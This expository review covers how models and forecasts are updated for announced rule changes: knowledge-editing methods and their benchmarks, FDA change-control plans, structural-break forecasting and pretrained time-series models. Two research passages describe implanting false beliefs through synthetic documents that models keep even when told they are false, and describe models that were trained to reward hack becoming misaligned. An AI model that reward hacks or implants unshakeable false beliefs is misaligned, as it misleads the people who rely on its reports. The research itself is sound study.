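*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why the older answer tends to disappear. It reports that in Llama 3 8B, early layers retrieve information about the subject in nearly the same form whatever the date in the question, and later layers combine it with the date. An edit in the early layers cannot produce different answers for two dates, because its input is almost identical for both. The method therefore looks for a single change that produces the old answer for an old date and the new answer for a new one, once the later layers have added the date.

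They tested it on 1,000 real changes, such as a person's employer or a country's head of state:

| Method | Right for the later date | Right for the earlier date | Both right | New answer when no date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5% | 15.7% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 12.8% | 11.4% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6% | 49.6% | 19.4% | 34.1% |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2% | 60.8% | 37.4% | 61.7% |

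AlphaEdit, an earlier method, is designed to leave other facts unchanged. Even with the best method, almost two thirds of the changes had at least one wrong answer, which is too many for legal advice. The main tests gave dates only as years, which would be enough for a reform that starts on 1 January but not for one that starts on 1 July.

Huang and colleagues train the model to give the new answer when a question has no date (last column), since most users don't state one. If an operator installed such an edit in November 2024, the model would answer undated questions incorrectly until New Year. To avoid this, the operator would have to install the edit on the effective date, or make the old answer the default and edit the model again later.

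A model also has to be able to use an edited fact to answer questions that depend on it. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on invented changes, such as a person becoming a citizen of another country. The models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time. When asked to name the head of state of that person's country without writing out their reasoning, they were right only about 30% of the time. They were right 51% to 54% of the time on equivalent questions about facts from their original training.

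Shi traced the failure to which part of the network fine-tuning had changed. The model answers the second part of the question using the country represented in its middle layers, but fine-tuning had mainly changed its final output. Copying the original model's representation of the new country into those middle layers largely fixed the answers. LEGIBLE, a training method that targets this representation, raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%.

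The fine-tuning also made the models lose other facts. They retained only 26% to 42% of previously learned facts of the same kind about other people and things, and 65% to 83% of unrelated facts. With LEGIBLE, they retained 46% to 66% and 79% to 92%, respectively. These losses come from intensive training, with 40 passes over a handful of sentences about a single change. The 30% is probably too pessimistic for current assistants, because a model allowed to reason in writing can state the new fact before using it.

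Carry-over is also weak on other benchmarks. In *ScEdit* (2025), fine-tuning on real updates raised the success rate on direct questions from 44% to 87%, but only from 42% to 53% when the same facts had to appear inside step-by-step instructions. *SUIT* (2025) reports that after an edit with AlphaEdit, a model correctly answered 48% of questions that combine the new fact with another one, and 21% of those that ask for a logical consequence, such as a new brother after a change of parents. Both figures come from the RippleEdits benchmark, which may overstate how well the methods work. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of that benchmark's test answers appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right by copying.

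### Training on documents written in advance

A model learns most facts from many texts that mention them in passing, and synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a certain claim is true. A language model proposed kinds of documents that would exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of them, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages to keep Llama from bringing up the claim everywhere.

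They did this for 24 false claims, one at a time, and compared the results with those of AlphaEdit and of a persuasive system prompt. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the models would apply it in other tasks, they had them write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Models trained on the documents consistently used the implanted claim in such tasks, except when it was absurd. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Models given the system prompt also generally used the claim, but often abandoned it when challenged. Training on varied documents worked better than training on paraphrases of the same description.

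This is the best evidence of carry-over for any method of changing the weights, and the method suits an announced change because the operator doesn't have to wait for real documents. Once the reform had been promulgated, an operator could have generated letters, guides and invented cases dated 2025 in which tenants object by email, and others dated 2024 in which an emailed objection fails. It is unclear whether the model would then switch at the right date, because the claims Slocum and colleagues implanted did not have an old and a new version. Generating 40,000 documents is also a lot of work for one phrase in one section, when a dated notice in the prompt carries over to related tasks too.

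Persistence can also be a problem. The trained models mostly kept to the implanted claims even when told in a prompt that their training had included something false. Suppose an operator had used this method in 2025 to teach a model that the AI Act's high-risk duties start on 2 August 2026. After the postponement, a correction in the prompt might not have been enough, and the operator might have had to retrain the model.

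When a rule changes, training also has to replace the old rule the model learned. Jose and Stastny (2026) found in *Shallow Beliefs* that synthetic documents had predictable effects on what models learned later when the documents introduced a new association, but unpredictable effects when they contradicted an existing one. They tested whether documents approving of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) would keep models trained to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. The models described reward hacking favorably but became misaligned anyway. Legal rules are a very different subject, but this result is a reason to test whether an updated model can work out the consequences of a new rule as well as state it.

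### Changes approved in advance

In regulated fields, an operator may need permission before changing a model. If the authority begins its review only when a new rule takes effect, the outdated model stays in use during the review. Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device, which may be software. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their risks and benefits.

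The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial change. As adopted in 2024, Article 43(4) exempts systems that continue to learn in use if the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

A change of medical codes shows what such a plan could contain. On 1 October 2024, the American version of the international disease classification gained three codes for obesity, E66.811 to E66.813, one for each class of severity. Suppose a device predicts complications after surgery from a patient's record, including the diagnosis codes. Without an update, it would ignore the new codes and could treat a severely obese patient as if the record did not mention obesity. The manufacturer's plan might look like this:

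| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | The device accepts the three new codes as inputs. Its purpose, users and output stay the same. |
| Protocol: data | Add the new codes to copies of old records that include the patient's body mass index, which determines the class. |
| Protocol: test | Retrain on the converted records. Release the update only if AUC on separate converted records is within 0.01 of the old model's AUC on the originals, overall and for each class. |
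| Protocol: timing | Apply the update to records dated 1 October 2024 or later, and keep the old model for earlier ones. |
| Risk assessment | Doctors may record obesity more often once the codes exist. Check the share of patients with each code every month, and return to the previous codes through a fixed conversion table if the predictions deteriorate. |

The plan works because old records already contain what the reform renamed. The manufacturer can therefore create realistic examples of post-reform records before the reform takes effect, but these won't reflect any change in how often doctors use the codes.

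A new treatment guideline is harder to plan for. If surgeons start giving a drug to patients they previously left untreated, the risk of complications itself changes, and the manufacturer cannot work out by how much by converting old records. The plan could still set the date of the first recalibration, the number of new outcomes it requires and what the device displays until then. If the guideline changed the device's intended use, the manufacturer would need a new application, because the FDA expects changes under a plan to stay within that use.

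## Estimating the size of an effect that past data do not contain

An operator who knows the effective date knows when a numerical forecast should change, but not by how much. Take a seller with average monthly sales of 100 units, whose product will cost 10% more from 1 January because of a new tax. A forecaster can mark the tax with an event indicator D, which is 0 in every month before January and 1 from then on. A simple regression for sales y in month t is then

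y_t = a + b · D_t + e_t

where a is average sales without the tax, b is the effect of the tax and e_t is random variation. The usual method, least squares, chooses the a and b that minimize Σ(y_t − a − b · D_t)² over the past months. In all of those months D is 0, so b · D_t is 0 whatever b is. An effect of −12 fits the past exactly as well as 0 or +50. Statisticians call such a coefficient unidentified. The past data determine a, but the forecast for January is a + b.

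Software often produces a forecast anyway. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, sets b to 0, and a decision tree never splits on an input that never varied, so both will forecast 100 for January. In a neural network, the weights attached to an input that is always 0 keep their random starting values unless the training method shrinks unused weights. If they keep those values, switching the indicator on in January will change the forecast by an arbitrary amount.

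The forecaster therefore has to get b from somewhere other than the past values of the series.

### Comparable events and restated records

A similar past event may provide an estimate of the effect's size. Japan raised its consumption tax from 5% to 8% on 1 April 2014, having last raised it, from 3% to 5%, in April 1997. Consumption grew by 2.1% in the quarter before each rise, according to Daiwa Institute of Research's *Jan-Mar 2014 First Preliminary GDP Estimate* (2014). A forecaster who reused the 1997 figure would have been right about the first quarter of 2014. One who scaled it up because the new rise was one and a half times as large would have forecast 3.2%. A single past event can't show whether the effect grows with the size of the tax rise. Several events would give an average and a rough spread. Planners often make such comparisons from memory, and a later section covers how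 well they do.

Actuaries and tax modellers often estimate the effect of a rule change by recalculating past records under the new rules. Suppose an insurer will raise its excess, the part of each loss that customers pay themselves, from €200 to €500. On past losses of €300, €800 and €2,000, it paid €2,500 in total. With the new excess it would have paid €1,800, so the estimated fall in payouts is 28%. The method would not work if the insurer were cutting the excess from €500 to €200, because customers had no reason to report losses between those amounts.

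Tax modellers do the same with a sample of tax returns. Restating assumes that people will behave as before, so the seller can use it to work out how much tax last year's sales would have incurred, but not how many customers the higher price will put off.

### Price elasticities

To estimate the effect, the seller needs a relation between price and sales. A price elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of −1.2, a 10% price rise lowers sales by 12% under a linear approximation, from 100 to 88. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the forecast is 100 × 1.1^(−1.2), or 89.2.

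The seller can estimate an elasticity because the price varied in the past, even though the tax indicator did not. Castle and colleagues note more generally that a break in an outcome requires a break in one of its causes. A forecaster who can express the announcement as a known change in an input with a known effect no longer needs the unidentified coefficient.

The British money example shows this working, though only in hindsight. Hendry and Mizon (2001), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts*, report that holdings of M1, a narrow measure of money, grew by more than 40% in a couple of years after banks began to pay interest on current accounts. Equations that measured the cost of holding money by the interest rate on other assets failed badly, but otherwise identical equations remained constant when the new interest on current accounts was subtracted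 from that rate. People had apparently responded to the cost of holding money as they always had. But to make this adjustment in 1984, a forecaster would have had to predict how much interest the banks would pay.

A sales forecast based on an elasticity can be wrong for several reasons. If the seller estimated the elasticity from short sales promotions, it is probably too large, because customers stock up when they know a low price will end. The seller may also absorb part of the tax, although Japanese shops passed on the full increase when the rate rose from 3% to 5% in 1997. Cashin (2017), in *The Household Expenditure Response to a Consumption Tax Rate Increase*, finds that taxed prices rose by just under 2% between March and April, and full pass-through implies 1.9%. Finally, the elasticity is itself an estimate, and a standard error of 0.3 in it means a standard error of 3 units in the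 sales forecast.

Cashin also tested whether such a relation carries over to another country. He fitted a model of household spending to the Japanese rise and used it to predict the response to New Zealand's rise from 10% to 12.5% in July 1989. The predicted spending paths resembled the actual ones. This is only one test, but it is stronger evidence than a good fit to the Japanese data, because the model had not been fitted to New Zealand's data.

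### Adding a policy effect to a statistical forecast

A structural model, which represents causes such as prices and tax rates, can be right about the effect of a tax and wrong about the level of sales. Suppose a competitor opened in the autumn and the seller's monthly sales fell from 120 to 100. A structural model estimated on earlier data doesn't include the competitor, so it forecasts 120 without the tax and 105.6 with it. A simple statistical forecast that repeats the latest level gives 100, which reflects the competitor but not the tax.

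Hendry and Mizon recommend combining the two like this:

combined forecast = statistical forecast + (structural forecast with the policy − structural forecast without it)

Economic models usually use logarithms, where adding a difference is equivalent to applying a percentage change. The structural model's two forecasts differ by 12%, and taking 12% off the statistical forecast of 100 gives 88. The structural model's error about the level cancels out because both of its forecasts contain that error.

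Forecasters often average two models when they don't know which to trust. Here the average of 100 and 105.6 is 102.8, which is worse than the statistical forecast alone. The average includes only half of the tax effect and brings back half of the structural model's error about the competitor.

Hendry and Mizon prove that the combined forecast is unbiased if the structural model has the right response to policy and the new policy does not alter that response. They concede that this is a strong assumption and that the correction will not be so exact in real applications. But including an estimated effect still beats assuming no effect whenever the estimate has the right sign and is less than twice the true size. If the true effect of the tax on sales is −12 units, any estimate between 0 and −24 improves the forecast.

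They give a model of taxes and benefits as an example of a useful structural model. It may accurately predict how much revenue a new tax rate will add but still forecast total revenue badly because consumer spending or inflation has changed. A poor forecasting record is therefore not enough reason to reject a model's estimate of a policy's effect.

### When the change may not go ahead

The forecast of 88 assumes that the tax takes effect. If the probability of that is 0.8, and sales otherwise stay at 100, the mean forecast is

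0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 100 = 90.4

The uncertainty about the tax adds 0.8 × 0.2 × (100 − 88)² = 23.04 to the variance. If ordinary monthly variation has a standard deviation of 2, and so a variance of 4, the total variance is 27.04 and the total standard deviation is 5.2.

Sales will be around 88 with the tax and around 100 without it, so the mean of 90.4 matches neither outcome. Many forecasting systems report only a mean and a standard deviation, which users tend to read as a bell curve. A bell curve centred on 90.4 with a standard deviation of 5.2 gives a 24% chance of sales between 92 and 96. The actual chance is about 2%, because that range lies between the two outcomes. The curve's 95% interval runs from 80.2 to 100.6, but if parliament drops the tax, there is a 38% chance that sales will exceed the upper limit.

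The mean is still the right number for some purposes, such as adding up expected revenue over many independent products, but it is a poor guide to how much stock to order for January. If an unsold unit costs the seller as much as a missed sale, the best order is the median, about 88.6. If a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold unit, the best order is the 90th percentile, which is 100. A system should therefore report both forecasts and the probability of each. When parliament decides, the system can switch to the forecast that matches the decision without estimating anything again.

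### The American tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country, with higher rates for many of them. The higher rates took effect on 9 April. Shortly before 1 p.m. that day, Goldman Sachs forecast a recession with a probability of 65%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Goldman Sachs walks back recession prediction after Trump pauses tariffs* (2025). Trump then announced a pause, and Goldman withdrew the forecast at 2:10 p.m. The order for the pause, *Modifying Reciprocal Tariff Rates To Reflect Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment* (Federal Register, 2025), replaced the country-specific rates with 10% for 90 days, except for China, whose rate it raised from 84% to 125%.

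Goldman's two forecasts each assumed a particular policy. With the full tariffs, its economists expected the average tariff rate to rise by at least 20 percentage points and the economy to shrink by 1% over the year. They thought a quick reversal was unlikely but said it would reduce the risk of recession (quoted in Calculated Risk, 2025, *Trump Drops Tariffs to 10%*). After the pause, they returned to forecasting a tariff rise of about 15 points, growth of 0.5% and a 45% risk of recession (Townhall, 2025). At even odds of a pause, the average growth forecast would have been −0.25%, which Goldman expected under neither policy.

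The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was about to publish its world forecasts. In the foreword to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025), its chief economist recounts that staff threw out nearly finished projections after 2 April and redid more than two months' work in under ten days. In place of the usual baseline, they published a "reference forecast" based on policies as of 4 April, along with alternatives. The IMF's *April 2025 WEO Chapter 1 Presentation* (2025) gives these figures for world growth:

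| Policies assumed | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 April | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| As of 4 April | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| After the pause of 9 April | 2.8% | 2.9% |

The pause that overturned Goldman's forecast for the United States hardly changed the IMF's forecast for the world. MNI's *IMF Slashes Growth Outlook, Says CenBank Independence Key* quotes the IMF chief economist's explanation that American and Chinese tariffs remained high overall and uncertainty had not declined. When two policies lead to nearly the same outcome, a forecaster loses little by averaging over them. The outcomes can be close for one quantity and far apart for another, so it is worth calculating the forecast under each policy before deciding whether to average.

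Later events were more complicated than "goes ahead" or "does not". In July the president ordered the pause extended to 1 August (PSA BDP, 2025, *Extending the Modification of the Reciprocal Tariff Rates*), and the tariffs took effect that month. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck them down, and the government had to refund importers (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*). A replacement tariff of 10% could last only 150 days without Congress's approval and ended in July. In December importers sued for refunds of that tariff too (Bramwell, 2026, *Trump’s Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds*). A forecaster in April 2025 could not have listed all of this, but could reasonably have included "postponed" and "reversed later" as scenarios.

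### Buying ahead and the slump afterwards

People who know that a price will rise can buy before it does. An announced tax therefore affects sales before its effective date, and the first months under the tax are a poor guide to its lasting effect. The Japanese rise of April 2014 shows the pattern in changes from one quarter to the next:

| | January to March 2014 | April to June 2014 |
|---|---|---|
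| GDP | +1.5% | −1.7% |
| Private consumption | +2.1% | −5.0% |

The GDP figures are from IHS Markit and the consumption figures from Daiwa. Sales of durable goods, which are the easiest to buy early, fell by 18.9% in the second quarter, according to Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting (2014).

Forecasters expected consumption to fall but misjudged by how much. Daiwa Institute of Research's *Apr-Jun 2014 1st Preliminary GDP Estimate* (2014) calls the 5.0% drop a surprise. The forecast for total GDP, −1.8%, was almost exactly right, but only because firms' inventories grew unexpectedly and added a percentage point. A forecaster who checked only total GDP would have concluded that the estimate of the tax effect was good.

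In June 2014, economists at Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting wrote that the question was whether spending would fall by as much as it had risen or by more. If consumption in late 2013 is set at 100, it rose to 102.1 before the tax. If households had only moved 2.1 units of spending forward, consumption would have been 97.9 in the next quarter, a fall of 4.1%. It actually fell 5.0%, to 97.0. Most of the fall could therefore be the reversal of the earlier rise, leaving about 0.9 units for a lasting effect or other causes. This rough calculation ignores any growth that would have happened anyway and any early buying in 2013.

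Sources disagree about how much of the loss lasted. A government report put the drop in private spending at 0.2 percentage points of GDP from April to September, according to The Japan Times' *Tax hike may have lowered private spending by ¥1 trillion* (2015). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Japan’s first consumption tax hike was demand disaster* puts the immediate fall at about 1.5 points of GDP and argues that consumption never recovered. Real wages were also weak, in part because the central bank's policies were raising prices, so the national totals can't show how much of the fall the tax increase caused.

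Cashin's study of the 1997 rise is better evidence on timing because it uses monthly records from individual households. Compared with what they would have spent without the rise, households spent 8% more on durable goods two months before it and 23% more in the last month. In that last month, they also spent 9% more on storable goods, such as toilet paper, but only 1.5% more on perishables and eating out. Purchases of durable and storable goods then dropped sharply and returned to their earlier trend within a few months.

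Parliament had set the target date for that rise in 1994, but the rise became certain only with the budget of December 1996. The large effects nevertheless came in the last month or two before it took effect. An announcement can also have its own effect. In a model by Cashin and Unayama, consumption falls when households learn of a tax rise, if feeling poorer outweighs the wish to buy early, and falls again when the rise takes effect.

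For the seller, suppose customers bring 15 units forward from January to December. If the tax goes ahead, sales will be 115 in December, 73 in January and 88 from February. A forecaster who compared December with January would find a fall of 37% and infer an elasticity of −3.7 instead of −1.2. If parliament cancels the tax at the last minute, customers will still have the extra units they bought in December, and January's sales will be 85 instead of 100. A single indicator that switches on in January cannot represent these effects, so the model needs separate terms for the months before the tax, the slump and the lasting effect.

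The American tariffs also prompted importers to buy early. Transport Topics (2025) reports that imports surged in early 2025 and then fell at an annual rate of 29.8% in the second quarter. Because GDP statistics subtract imports, GDP shrank at a rate of 0.5% before the main tariffs and grew at 3.3% afterwards, the opposite of the Japanese pattern. The pauses prolonged the early buying. Center for Global Development (2025) found that importers were still buying early from most countries in July, so the data did not yet show the full effect of the tariffs.

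### Correcting the forecast when new data arrive

Once the tax is in force, the forecaster can learn from errors. An intercept correction adds the latest error to the next forecast. If the forecast for March was 88 and sales were 82, the corrected forecast for April is 82.

The correction removes a lasting error after one month, but it also treats that month's random variation as if it were lasting. Hendry and Mizon show that this doubles the variance of the forecast error. With a monthly standard deviation of 2, the variance rises from 4 to 8. The correction is therefore worth making if the lasting error is larger than 2 units.

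The forecaster doesn't know how much of the miss will last, but can correct for part of it. If the estimated tax effect had a standard error of 3, its variance is 9, compared with 4 for monthly variation. The forecaster should then correct for 9/(9 + 4), or 69%, of the miss, which gives 83.8 for April. A less certain estimate would justify a larger correction.

Differencing is a related method. The forecaster predicts changes instead of levels, so that an outdated average no longer matters. The simplest version forecasts that next month's sales will equal this month's. Hendry and Mizon's version forecasts that the next change will equal the last one. Both recover quickly from a single jump in the level, but they do badly when customers buy ahead. The table applies them to the seller's sales, leaving out random variation:

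| Month | Sales | Forecast: same level as last month | Forecast: same change as last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 115 | 100 | 100 |
| January | 73 | 115 | 130 |
| February | 88 | 73 | 31 |
| March | 88 | 88 | 103 |
| April | 88 | 88 | 88 |

Both methods treat the surge and the slump as lasting changes. The forecaster should remove the expected early buying from the data before using either method, or keep the estimate of 88 until the surge and slump have passed.

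A model that fits past breaks closely does not necessarily forecast better. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted two models to British monthly GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the Covid-19 lockdowns. The first predicted each month only from the month before. It fitted the lockdown period very poorly but forecast 2021 and early 2022 well, because its forecasts in effect stayed close to the latest value. The second also included indicators for the sudden drops and recoveries. It fitted the past well but forecast badly, probably because the lockdowns had also changed how strongly each month's GDP depended on the previous month's. Indicators for the level alone cannot capture that change.

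### How much old data to keep

After three months under the tax, the forecaster could estimate average sales from those months alone. That estimate has no bias from the old regime, but it is noisy. Adding 57 months from before the tax reduces the noise and introduces a bias. If n₁ is the number of old months, n₂ the number of new ones, and σ the standard deviation of monthly variation, using only the new months is better when the break is larger than

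σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 57 old months, 3 new ones and σ = 2, the threshold is 1.2 units. With 12 new months it falls to 0.6, because the forecaster needs the old data less.

This is a special case of a result by Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* Their test checks whether a break is large enough that dropping the older data would improve the forecast, while ordinary tests check only whether there was a break. When the date of the break is known, as with an announced change, the test statistic has to exceed 7.00 instead of the usual 3.84. They applied a version for unknown dates to 130 monthly American economic series, using ten-year moving windows. With a model that used one past month, a standard test found a break in 21.9% of the windows, and their test found a large enough break in 10.2%. With six past months, the figures were 11.4%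 and 3.7%. Forecasts that allowed only for the breaks their test found were more accurate on average.

Instead of choosing between all and none of the old data, a forecaster can give it less weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2011), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the best weights for a series with one break. Let λ be the size of the break divided by σ. Each new month should then count 1 + n₁λ² times as much as each old one. The table shows their results for 95 observations before the break and 5 after it, as the mean squared forecast error relative to weighting all 100 equally:

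| Method | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.971 | 0.628 | 0.260 |
| Best weights | 0.901 | 0.610 | 0.258 |

The weights help most when the break is small, since discarding the old data works almost as well when the break is large. These figures are for the rare case in which the forecaster knows both the date and the size of the break. Pesaran and colleagues also derive weights for uncertain breaks. They find that the date matters more for these weights than the size does, and an announcement usually gives the date.

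The tax lowers the seller's sales by 12 units, so λ is 6, and with the best weights the 57 old months get less than 1% of the total weight. But the forecaster can first multiply the old sales by 0.88 to allow for the expected effect. If the new average turns out to be 87 instead of 88, the remaining gap is 1 unit and λ is 0.5. The old months should then get 55% of the total weight, so even an imperfect estimate of the effect makes most of the old data useful again.

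## Pretrained time-series models given the date or the planned policy

The seller in the previous section had to build a model for a single series. A pretrained time-series model saves much of that work because its developers have already trained it on many series, so it can forecast a new one without further training. Several recent models accept covariates for future dates, so an operator can enter a coming change before it takes effect.

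These covariates can tell the model when the change comes, what it is, or both. If a tax will raise the seller's price from 100 to 110 on 1 January, a count of the months left gives only the date, while a planned price of 110 from January onwards also gives the new price. Researchers have tested the two kinds of information separately, with very different results.

### How a model takes inputs for future dates

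Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, describe one such model, developed at Amazon. Suppose the seller gives it 60 months of sales and prices, along with the planned prices for the next six months. The model then takes four steps:

1. It lines up both series over all 66 months, fills the unknown future sales with zeros and marks them as unknown.
2. It rescales each series using that series' own history, cuts it into short blocks and turns each block into a list of numbers.
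3. Its layers alternately combine information across time within each series and across the two series at the same time.
4. It outputs a range of quantiles for each future month, from the 1st to the 99th percentile.

The model infers the relation between prices and sales from the 60 months in its input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Ansari and colleagues prepared the model for this by training it on artificial groups of series linked by random formulas, some with a delay. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, letting the model combine series raised its average improvement over a simple seasonal forecast by 4.1 percentage points.

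Neither in-context learning nor a regression can identify the effect of a tax indicator that was 0 in all 60 months. The model's forecast may still change when the indicator switches to 1, but that change comes from its training on other series.

### What a known date adds

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, examined how much a model gains from the date. They used sequences of inputs x and outcomes y that follow one linear relation up to observation n and another after it:

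y_i = w₁ · x_i + noise, for i ≤ n

y_i = w₂ · x_i + noise, for i > n

A forecaster who doesn't know n can consider every possible change point k. For each one, the forecaster fits a regression to the observations after k and makes a prediction m_k. The best forecast is the average of these predictions,

ŷ = Σ α_k · m_k

where α_k is the probability of change point k given the data so far.

Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network used in Chronos-2 and most language models, can approximate this average as closely as required. Their construction keeps running totals of the data and subtracts the total up to k to isolate what came afterwards. It needs roughly one attention head per candidate. If the input contains the exact date, only one candidate remains, and the average reduces to a single prediction based only on data from the new regime.

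Knowing the date of the change helps a model discard old data, but just after the change there are no data from the new regime. The formula then returns the forecaster's starting assumption, which in this set-up is a prediction of zero.

The researchers also trained small transformers on sequences of 30 observations in which the relation changed at a random point between the 10th and the 20th. They tested them on 5,000 sequences that changed after the 12th, with four levels of information:

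| Information about the date | Error just after the change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost ten times that of a model with no data | Takes several more observations |
| Range of possible dates | About the same | About the same |
| Exact date, given once it has passed | About the same | Matches the last row from the next prediction |
| Exact date, given in advance | About that of a model with no data | Improves as new data arrive |

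The first two rows match because the model without information had learned the range from its training sequences. Advance notice also improved predictions before the change, since the model did not have to allow for the possibility that the change had already happened. After the change, advance notice prevented only one very large error because the models predicted one step at a time. A seller who forecasts the next six months in December could get all six wrong without the date.

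In one variant, the new relation was almost exactly the reverse of the old one. A model given the date learned to reverse what it had inferred from the old data, because all its training sequences had contained the same reversal. It did about as well as the best possible method. The seller who multiplies old sales by 0.88 must likewise get the multiplier from outside the series.

### Tests on diseases and central bank announcements

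Dudley and colleagues then gave dates to the pretrained model TabPFN, which forecasts from a table with one row per time step. The first test used Thai infectious disease data from 1980 to 2021, divided into windows of 30 observations around known policy changes. Each row contained the time, the rescaled disease figure and a label for whether the policy was expected to raise or lower that figure. Two versions added the row's position relative to the policy change, one as a plain distance and the other as a wave-like code. The model also received the other windows as examples, and forecast three steps ahead.

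Adding the date reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. The advantage shrank as observations from after the change accumulated.

This result is consistent with the point that a date supplies no new data, because the data came from the other windows. They showed what had happened after earlier policy changes, and the date indicated when to expect something similar. An operator without comparable episodes should not expect the same gain. An operator would also need to know the direction of the policy's effect, because even the version without dates had that label.

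The second test covered scheduled announcements by the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. The model forecast the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 share index from the previous ten values, the latest change, and the five-day average and variability. Two versions added the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement, again as a distance or a wave-like code. Each model learned from about three years of data and made forecasts for the next 21 business days, and then the window moved forward.

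For both series, the plain distance gave the lowest error, followed by the wave-like code and then the version without dates. These errors are averages over all days, so they do not show how much the date helped around announcements. The Committee normally meets eight times a year, so each three-year window contained about two dozen earlier announcements. The model could learn from these how the series usually behave around a meeting, but the date could not indicate whether the next decision would be a rise or a cut.

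### Policies that the history does not contain

*CovNovBench* tests models that receive the planned policy itself. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, compare the future values of a treatment, such as a discount or a drug, with its past values in the same series. They distinguish these cases:

| Case | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | All future values lie within the past range or set | Repeating an earlier discount |
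| Out of support | A number goes above its past maximum or below its past minimum | A 40% discount after discounts below 20% |
| Policy switch | A new policy starts after a history with a different one | "Buy one, get one" after ordinary discounts |
| Policy onset | A policy starts after a history with none | A product's first discount |

The benchmark has 88,476 series from four sources. One is a simulator of tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Another contains German river flows, with the flow upstream as the treatment. The last two use records from intensive care, one with real treatments and blood pressure and the other with simulated treatments and outcomes. Pan and colleagues ran six pretrained models, including Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, a version of TabPFN for time series. The table gives the range of the six models' errors, where 1 is the size of a typical change from one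 step to the next in the series' past:

| Source | In distribution | Out of support | Policy switch | Policy onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour simulator | 0.53–1.06 | 0.68–1.29 | 1.80–2.16 | 23.05–30.83 |
| Rivers, moderate departure | 1.06–1.53 | 1.90–3.07 | – | – |
| Rivers, extreme departure | 1.06–1.53 | 5.41–9.56 | – | – |
| Real intensive care | 0.53–1.06 | – | 0.65–1.23 | 0.82–1.42 |
| Simulated intensive care | 1.14–1.69 | – | 1.27–1.69 | 2.55–2.88 |

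In 52 of 54 comparisons that held the model and source fixed, error was higher out of distribution than in distribution. In the tumour simulator, the start of the policy raised error by a factor of roughly 24 to 57.

That factor probably exaggerates the difference. An untreated tumour grows smoothly, so its past changes are small, which makes the scaled error from missing a treatment effect large. The histories also differ, because the in-distribution tumours had already received treatment. Even so, no model could have inferred the size of the treatment effect from an untreated history.

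The models' directional accuracy, the share of steps on which they correctly predicted a rise or a fall, was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was this low on the river data even in distribution, so unfamiliar treatments do not fully explain it. For policy onset in the tumour simulator, four of the six models did worse than guessing. At the steps where the treatment changed, Chronos-2 predicted the direction correctly only 22% of the time. It apparently kept extending the tumour's earlier growth even though its input included the coming treatment.

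Pan and colleagues did not run the models without the treatment input, so the benchmark cannot show whether entering an unfamiliar policy is better than leaving it out. The results do suggest that how an operator describes a change matters. A new tax entered as an indicator is a policy onset, while the same tax entered as a price of 110 is at worst out of support. In the tumour simulator, out-of-support cases were far easier than policy onsets.

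Pan and colleagues suggest two possible remedies. One is to retrieve other series in which the policy was active, much as in the Thai test. The other is to add a written description, which requires a forecaster that can read text.

### Familiar relations at unfamiliar values

In *WhatIf-Bench*, Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested a more favourable case, where the history shows how the covariate affects the series, but not at the planned value. They took 100 series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. They added events that multiply one to five covariates by chosen factors for a limited time, and calculated the effect on each series with fixed formulas.

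For example, one formula gives a server's power use as 105.5 watts when idle, plus a part that grows with its clock speed. A server that normally uses 125.5 watts would use 147.7 watts when an event doubles the speed and 280.9 watts when another multiplies it by eight. A model that has seen these events might have to forecast power use when the speed is multiplied by 15, which is 436.3 watts.

Each history has two possible futures. A Replay future repeats the covariate values of a past event, and a Novel future goes beyond anything in the history. After dropping tasks with very small effects, the researchers had 37,665 tasks. They scored each model by its skill, the percentage by which it reduced the error of a forecast that repeats the last value:

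| Model | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high reasoning effort | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL, a pretrained time-series model | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost, a combination of decision trees | 65.0% | 6.7% |
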